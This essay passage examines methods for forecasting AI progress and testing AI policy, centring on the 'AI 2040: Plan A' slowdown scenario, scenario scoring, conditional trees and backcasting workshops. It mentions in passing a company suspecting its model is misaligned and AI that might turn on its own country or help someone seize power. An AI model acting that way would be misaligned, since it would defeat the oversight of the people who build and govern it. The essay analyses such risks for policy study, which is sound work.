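Corrections nearly halved the model's estimated probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, but the story stayed the same. The dates in earlier models had similar problems. Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain, was right about a great deal, including the value of making models larger. But its central date for AGI, in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible", according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

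Shared assumptions can also be built into a model's structure. Thousands of simulated runs with different inputs provide no evidence for these assumptions, because every run contains them. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI research to AI that beats experts at everything as just another research milestone. Sceptics about fast takeoff mostly dispute that step, and AI Futures Project says it calculates general abilities "very roughly".

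The model made the team's reasoning much easier to check. An outsider found a bug in it and showed which numbers determined the forecast date, and the team paid him $500. Nobody can check a narrative scene, such as a committee voting to race ahead, in the same way. Where an input comes from outside the team, as METR's measurements do, the model also gives the story some support, but only for the part about automating coding and research.

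### Breaking a scenario into scored questions

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a different combination in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, in which the forecasters need not be the people who wrote the scenarios. Planners first write several contrasting scenarios. For each one, they look for early events that would be more likely if that future were coming, and turn these into a cluster of questions with dates and clear answers. Forecasters give probabilities and revise them as news arrives. The planners can then see which future is becoming more likely, and the forecasters build a record that others can score.

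*AI 2027* partly joined numerical forecasts to a scenario. AI Futures Project says it put a lot of effort into "concrete, falsifiable predictions", but the story gives a single figure or event for each rather than a probability. Someone might go further with a passage like this invented one: "By the end of 2027, AI does most of the research at the leading American company. Its models pull far ahead of every rival's. Officials who fear China decide not to slow it down."

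| Claim | Scoreable question | Answer in the story |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research | Before 1 January 2028, will METR publish a central estimate that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI at least three times as fast? | Yes |
| Its models pull far ahead | Will the public model with the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2027 still be unmatched by any other company's public model on 30 June 2028? | Yes |
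| Officials do not slow it down | Before 1 January 2028, will a US federal law or order take effect that makes an AI company pause or delay training a model? | No |

Suppose a reader persuaded by the story gives three events probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and a doubter gives them 15%, 10% and 10%. The first event happens and the other two do not. The persuaded reader's average Brier score is 0.14 and the doubter's is 0.25, where lower is better. The third event does not separate their scores, because both gave it the same probability. A question writer should look for events on which believers and doubters disagree.

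The three answers also aren't enough to work out the probability of the whole passage. Multiplying the persuaded reader's figures gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 18%, but this treats the events as independent, and a company is more likely to pull ahead once AI has taken over its research. If the reader puts the chance of pulling ahead at 60% in that case, and the chance of no pause stays at 90%, the probability of the whole passage is 27%.

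Scoring questions like these tests the scenario only indirectly, because they are proxies that leave out parts of the story. METR might publish nothing even if AI does most of the research, and no question here covers the officials' fear of China.

### Conditional trees and panels

A conditional tree connects near-term questions to an ending that nobody can score yet. The forecaster gives the probability of an early event, then the probability of the ending if the event happens and if it doesn't. For example, one forecaster gives a 40% chance that the answer to the first question in the table is yes. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 25% if it is yes and 5% if it is no. Her overall probability of catastrophe must then be 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 13%. If she had earlier said 30%, she needs to change at least one of her estimates.

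A sceptic might also put the chance of a yes at 40%, but put the chance of the catastrophe at 3% after a yes and 2% after a no. Learning the answer will change the first forecaster's estimate of the catastrophe a good deal and the sceptic's hardly at all. They should therefore look for their disagreement in a later step, perhaps whether automated research leads to AI that people can't control, and the next question in the tree should be about that.

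The Forecasting Research Institute asked people with opposing views to search together for the questions whose answers would most change their minds. Among the 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. When two groups start that far apart, a tree can show where they disagree, but scores on its early branches can't settle their disagreement about the later ones.

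Institutions can also ask a panel directly how probable a written scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel this about short descriptions of slower and faster AI progress. Somebody has to decide afterwards which description came true. One option is to let the panel vote, which means panelists are predicting the panel's later judgement. The institute had to revise the report described in its *Introducing LEAP* after titotal and others objected to how it had presented answers to a question of this type.

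The difference between a predicted share and a probability can change the result completely. Suppose two panelists both predict that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" in 2030. One thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone will choose it and a 75% chance that nobody will. The other is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose it. The first therefore sees a 25% chance that most of the panel will choose rapid progress, and the second sees no chance of that. To get a probability, the institute would have to ask each panelist how likely it is that a majority will choose that scenario.

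## Backcasts and detailed scenarios as tests of AI policy

A plan can be worth studying even if forecasters think nobody will follow it. Lovins and Robinson developed backcasting for such cases, and AI Futures Project applied it to AI in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for".

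### From the 2028 election to 2040

Thomas Larsen led the work, and his five co-authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland. The story runs year by year from the present, like *AI 2027*, but it treats the US government differently. Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs site Lawfare that they simply assumed the government would do what they recommend. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the story's text, says that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that would benefit them. The story therefore tries to predict how China would act if America did what the authors want.

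By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race at full speed | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up its lead over China | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even missile strikes | No |
| A | Agrees a slowdown that each country can verify | Yes |
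| S | Shuts down the development of more advanced AI | Yes |

The winner adopts Plan A, which then unfolds in five main steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records, and the authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. They put the chips in data centres that both countries' inspectors can audit. Conversations with customers stay private, but companies have to publish their AI research and how they train their models.
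3. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a limit on ability that both governments raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. They keep these systems under heavy guard and set vast numbers of them to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

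Most things in the story speed up, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the proposal as slowing everything down. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the economy is growing about 85% a year by 2032–33. A few years later, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a public dividend.

### Why a decade and not fifty years

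Alexander's main argument against waiting much longer, despite the dangers of AI, is that the deal would probably collapse. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the AI deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years and a 92% chance within fifty.

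His second reason is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss. The authors calculate that a secret Chinese project using them would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. As a rough check, Kokotajlo gave Lawfare his guess that research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the computing power. At that rate, a year's work would take about seven years with 1.5% of the computing power. The secret project would be slower still because China has less computing power than the United States, but it could speed up by copying everything that the open projects publish.

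Alexander's third reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so that eventually a university might own enough hardware to train a dangerous system.

These reasons support finishing within a decade or two, but they do not single out 2040. Alexander says that superintelligence arrives so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the aligned AI systems advise it. As with *AI 2027*, the year in the title is one of the least well-supported parts of the story.

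The deal could also fail halfway. By then the world might have 100 times as much computing power, which by Kokotajlo's rule would make research ten times as fast. A last stretch to superintelligence that would have taken a year before the deal would then take about five weeks. A failed slowdown could therefore be more dangerous than no slowdown. The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement for destroying all the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down.

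### Scenario scrutiny and the missing inspectors

AI Futures Project had described its method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* in October 2025, while it was working on the plan. It asks anyone with a proposal for AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is already acting in their own best interests. If someone is passing up an obvious advantage for no reason, the writer has probably made a mistake.

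Working this way exposed a mistake in the plan for the scenario. The plan was for the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI as good as the best human programmers. Each country would have good reason to cheat, so each would need to check what the other was doing in its data centres, and much of the technology for such checks did not exist. A crash programme to develop it was then added earlier in the story.

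Alexander thinks the technology to verify a deal would take one or two years to get ready, so work has to start in 2027 or 2028 if a president who takes office in January 2029 is to sign a verifiable deal that year. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Engineers can test both estimates without predicting whether the deal will happen.

The group's example about legal liability is less convincing, because the test depends heavily on which story one starts from. The group imagines that Congress has made AI companies strictly liable for harm, then turns to the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain suspects that its newest model is misaligned and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of lawsuits does not help much there, but the same policy may work well in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The group accepts that a policy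 can fail in one story and work in another, and suggests that supporters of a modest policy look for a story in which it matters, then ask how far they had to stretch the plot.

The group also says that passing the test is not enough. A builder needs a sensible blueprint to be considered for a contract, but the blueprint alone doesn't earn it. As with other stories written to a fixed ending, failures are more informative than successes. The group warns that a writer may become more confident while still confused about whatever the story skips.

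In the comments, one reader objected that leaders such as President Trump often act on ego or whim, so a story in which countries follow their interests will mislead. An author replied for AI Futures Project that incentives are only a sanity check. Needing a major power to act against its interests counts against a plan, unless there is a good argument that the power will do so. Another reader pointed out that every such story includes hidden assumptions about who has the authority to pause AI or enforce a rule. This point is awkward for Plan A, which gives the American president whatever wisdom the plan needs.

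The same method exposes a problem with Plan A's timing. In July Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and by November he and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The president in the story doesn't take office until 2029, so if their forecasts are right, the intelligence explosion could begin before anyone signs the deal meant to prevent it.

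The default date for the arrival of superintelligence is 2030, partly because that was Larsen's median and partly so that the scenarios would cover different years. That is reasonable for a set of scenarios, but a recommendation that depends on an election has less room for error. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

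### Twelve people write the history of 2045

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one-day workshop that used backcasting on AI. RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present problems, held it in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists and two former members of Congress.

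The organisers chose two pleasant endpoints, both set in 2045. In "Rising Choir", billions of people use an opinion-gathering AI tool to vote on everything from drinking fountains to treaties, and robots do more than 95% of daily tasks. In "The Singularis", people with and without AI implants live in harmony, and everyone works ten hours a week.

Each group took one endpoint and imagined that its members had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how the world got there. A journalist then interviewed a representative of each group as if that person were the author. Over lunch, historians presented three case studies, on workers displaced by machines, investment booms and crashes, and the monopolies of the late 19th century. The groups spent the afternoon revising their histories.

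In the morning, the Singularis group found a fairly specific path in which patients would ask for AI implants to treat chronic illness, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually turn into enhancements. This led the group to ask where treatment ends and enhancement begins, a question a regulator could start working on now.

The Rising Choir group mostly disputed its endpoint. Its members doubted that a decentralised tool would produce such good results, or that AI would make the world economy 20 times larger by 2045, which would require growth of about 16% a year for two decades. In the afternoon, they discussed how institutions might change, but they still thought AI would be less transformative than some people expect.

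Backcasting is harder when participants do not want or believe in the endpoint. RAND had used it before with people already committed to ending traffic deaths in the United States, but the AI group had no such shared goal. The organisers recommend that future participants write their own endpoints and include more data in them.

At the end of the day, participants discussed preventing monopolies, giving governments more technical expertise, and cooperating across borders. These are sensible aims, but people could easily have arrived at them without imagining 2045. The workshop did not produce anything as definite as the need to develop inspection technology by a certain year. (The organisers had also told participants to leave aside catastrophic risks, so the results have little bearing on the dangers that Plan A addresses.)

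Lempert and colleagues think the history lessons broadened the afternoon discussion. They may be right, but the groups had also had a morning to raise their objections, which could explain the change, and no comparison group skipped the lessons. The organisers acknowledge that they did no formal evaluation. They suggest surveying people before and after, and running some workshops without the history.

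### Testing a policy against several futures

Plan A works out one future in great detail. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, recommends testing each strategy against several futures. It argues that forecasts are weak, since AI experts disagree widely and forecasters on Metaculus barely beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. A government that can't tell which future is coming should at least find out which policies fail in which futures.

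The researcher first picks "strategic parameters", features of the world that affect which policy is best. Taking three possible dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty for alignment gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because one parameter can reverse the effect of another. For instance, if alignment turns out to be easy, an earlier date for AGI might be better because people would get the benefits sooner, even though a later date sounds safer.

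The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as parameters are added. One study of European competition law used five parameters and got 486 combinations, so it assessed each parameter separately and could not show how they interacted. Another used 14 parameters and got more than 15 million combinations, which it reduced to four scenarios by surveying experts. Those four are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, so scenario planning again depends on the forecasting it was supposed to avoid. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that if a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, somebody has to judge which are more likely. The group therefore presents scenario planning as a way to find the questions most worth forecasting.

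Convergence Analysis also wants more "theories of victory", or accounts of how humanity might avoid an existential catastrophe. A good one should be plausible, specify what people should do, and keep reducing the risk over time. Even a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. Plan A does well on the last two criteria. It specifies what governments should build and when, and predicts that the danger will fall sharply once AI is aligned. Most of the dispute about Plan A is over whether it is plausible.

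GO-Science, the British government's science office, wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* to test policy. The report combines six uncertainties into five contrasting scenarios and leaves out any action by the British government, so an official can add a policy to each scenario and ask what changes. With Plan A, the same people wrote both the policy and the world in which it succeeds, so they had far more opportunity to make the two fit.

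Much of the public argument about Plan A is about how it would do if superintelligence is not coming soon. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming soon. He prefers work that would be worthwhile either way, such as more secure computers and better defences against pandemics.

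| | Superintelligence could arrive around 2030 | AI remains an ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt Plan A | Its authors think it the least bad option | Mowshowitz thinks it would be a very large mistake |
| Buterin's defensive projects | Useful, but Mowshowitz thinks they would not be enough | Useful |
| Develop inspection technology | Needed for a verifiable deal | Several billion dollars, perhaps largely wasted |

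Developing the inspection technology looks much better in this comparison than adopting the whole plan now. It costs little compared with AI data centres, and it leaves the larger decision for later. Buterin also suggests that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have passed earlier red lines without stopping.

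### Desired or merely thought feasible?

Richard Ngo, a consultant who criticised drafts of Plan A for its authors, calls it an "optimistic forecast". He complains that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included only because nothing better seemed achievable. The most important example is the handover to AI in 2040. Readers who take Plan A as a recommendation will think the authors want to hand over power then, although Ngo would prefer a slower handover and, according to Mowshowitz, so would the authors.

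Larsen replies that a supplement sorts the parts of the story into the aspirational and the realistic. That should satisfy a careful reader, but Mowshowitz expects most people to know the plan only from a few key sentences, which are unlikely to include the distinction. The distinction matters most in negotiations, where an official who mistakes a compromise for a goal may settle for it when the other side would have accepted something better.

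Ngo also advised the authors to remove every date after the deal takes effect, because the pace from then on should depend on things that are hard to predict, such as progress in alignment research. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked it for leaving them out. But Ngo's version would keep the dates that governments most need to plan around, such as when to start developing inspection technology. The authors could define the later stages by conditions instead, with the last stage beginning when independent researchers agree that the AI systems are aligned.

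### An unlikely deal

The most common political objection is that neither government would sign. Some of the critics Mowshowitz quotes say that China will not accept a deal that keeps it behind, while America will insist on staying ahead. Alexander thinks China would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. That explains China's interest in a deal better than America's. Kokotajlo argues that America has a reason to sign because its own AI might turn on it, or let a president or chief executive take over the country, which were never risks with nuclear weapons.

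A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the scenario doesn't explain why the government wouldn't take over AI companies if voters are frightened and angry at them by 2028. The reader thinks the government has the legal powers to do so and that a takeover would be an easier promise to campaign on than a treaty with China. This objection is a good example of what scenario scrutiny is for, because it identifies an actor who could gain by departing from the scenario's path.

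Mowshowitz answers such objections by arguing that politics can change very quickly. In January 2020, few people expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars, and within months they had. The example shows that governments can take drastic action in a crisis, but not that they will choose this particular action. A crisis over AI might just as easily lead them to take over the companies or race faster.

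According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together these figures imply only about a 4 to 17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the authors, also says the plan is unlikely but argues that it is worth pushing for, because strong transparency and verification would help even if governments did the rest badly.

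Whether Greenblatt is right depends less on how likely Plan A is to be adopted than on how much campaigning can raise that likelihood. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without any policy, 15% under Plan A and 47% under a modest safety law. A campaign that raises the chance of Plan A from 10% to 12% reduces the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points. The same effort spent on the law might raise its chance from 40% to 60%, which reduces the risk by 0.6 points. Campaigning for Plan A is then slightly better, although the plan will probably not be adopted. If campaigning could raise Plan A's chance by only one point, the law would be the better choice.

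### Coherent plans and likely ones

The estimates of how many chips inspectors could find, how long a secret project would take and what the equipment would cost are evidence about whether Plan A could work. If they are right, two governments that wanted the deal could enforce it. They provide almost no evidence about whether the governments will want it. Much the same document would exist whether or not a deal was coming, so by the likelihood-ratio test, its existence should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance of a deal.

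Evidence about what will happen has to come from what people do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he was encouraged that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had responded favourably. This is some evidence of support for a slowdown, although signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than accepting Chinese inspectors.

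Publishing a plan can also make it more likely to happen, an effect forecasts usually aren't meant to have. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, when leaders adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. If Friedman is right, Plan A could matter a great deal in 2029 even if everybody ignores it until then. Researchers could look for this influence as Quist did with the Dutch backcasts, by checking some years later whether anyone had funded the inspection technology or copied parts of the plan into law.

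So far, the evidence that these methods improve policy comes mostly from people who use them. AI Futures Project says that writing out the plan changed its priorities, and RAND's organisers say that history enriched their workshop. AI Futures Project's account is more useful because it specifies the change, so others can judge whether it was an improvement. But a careful reader of an ordinary policy paper might also have noticed that the inspection technology was missing, and nobody has counted the flaws that writing out the plan failed to reveal.

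A trial would not be hard to arrange. Researchers could give several teams the same AI proposal and have half write it out as a scenario while the others spend the same time criticising it as a list of recommendations. Experts who did not know which method each team had used would score the flaws and remedies the teams identified, as experts did in the torpedo experiment with premortems. The researchers should also ask each team before and after the exercise how likely the proposal is to succeed. If the scenario writers found no more flaws than the others but became more confident, writing scenarios would be doing harm.
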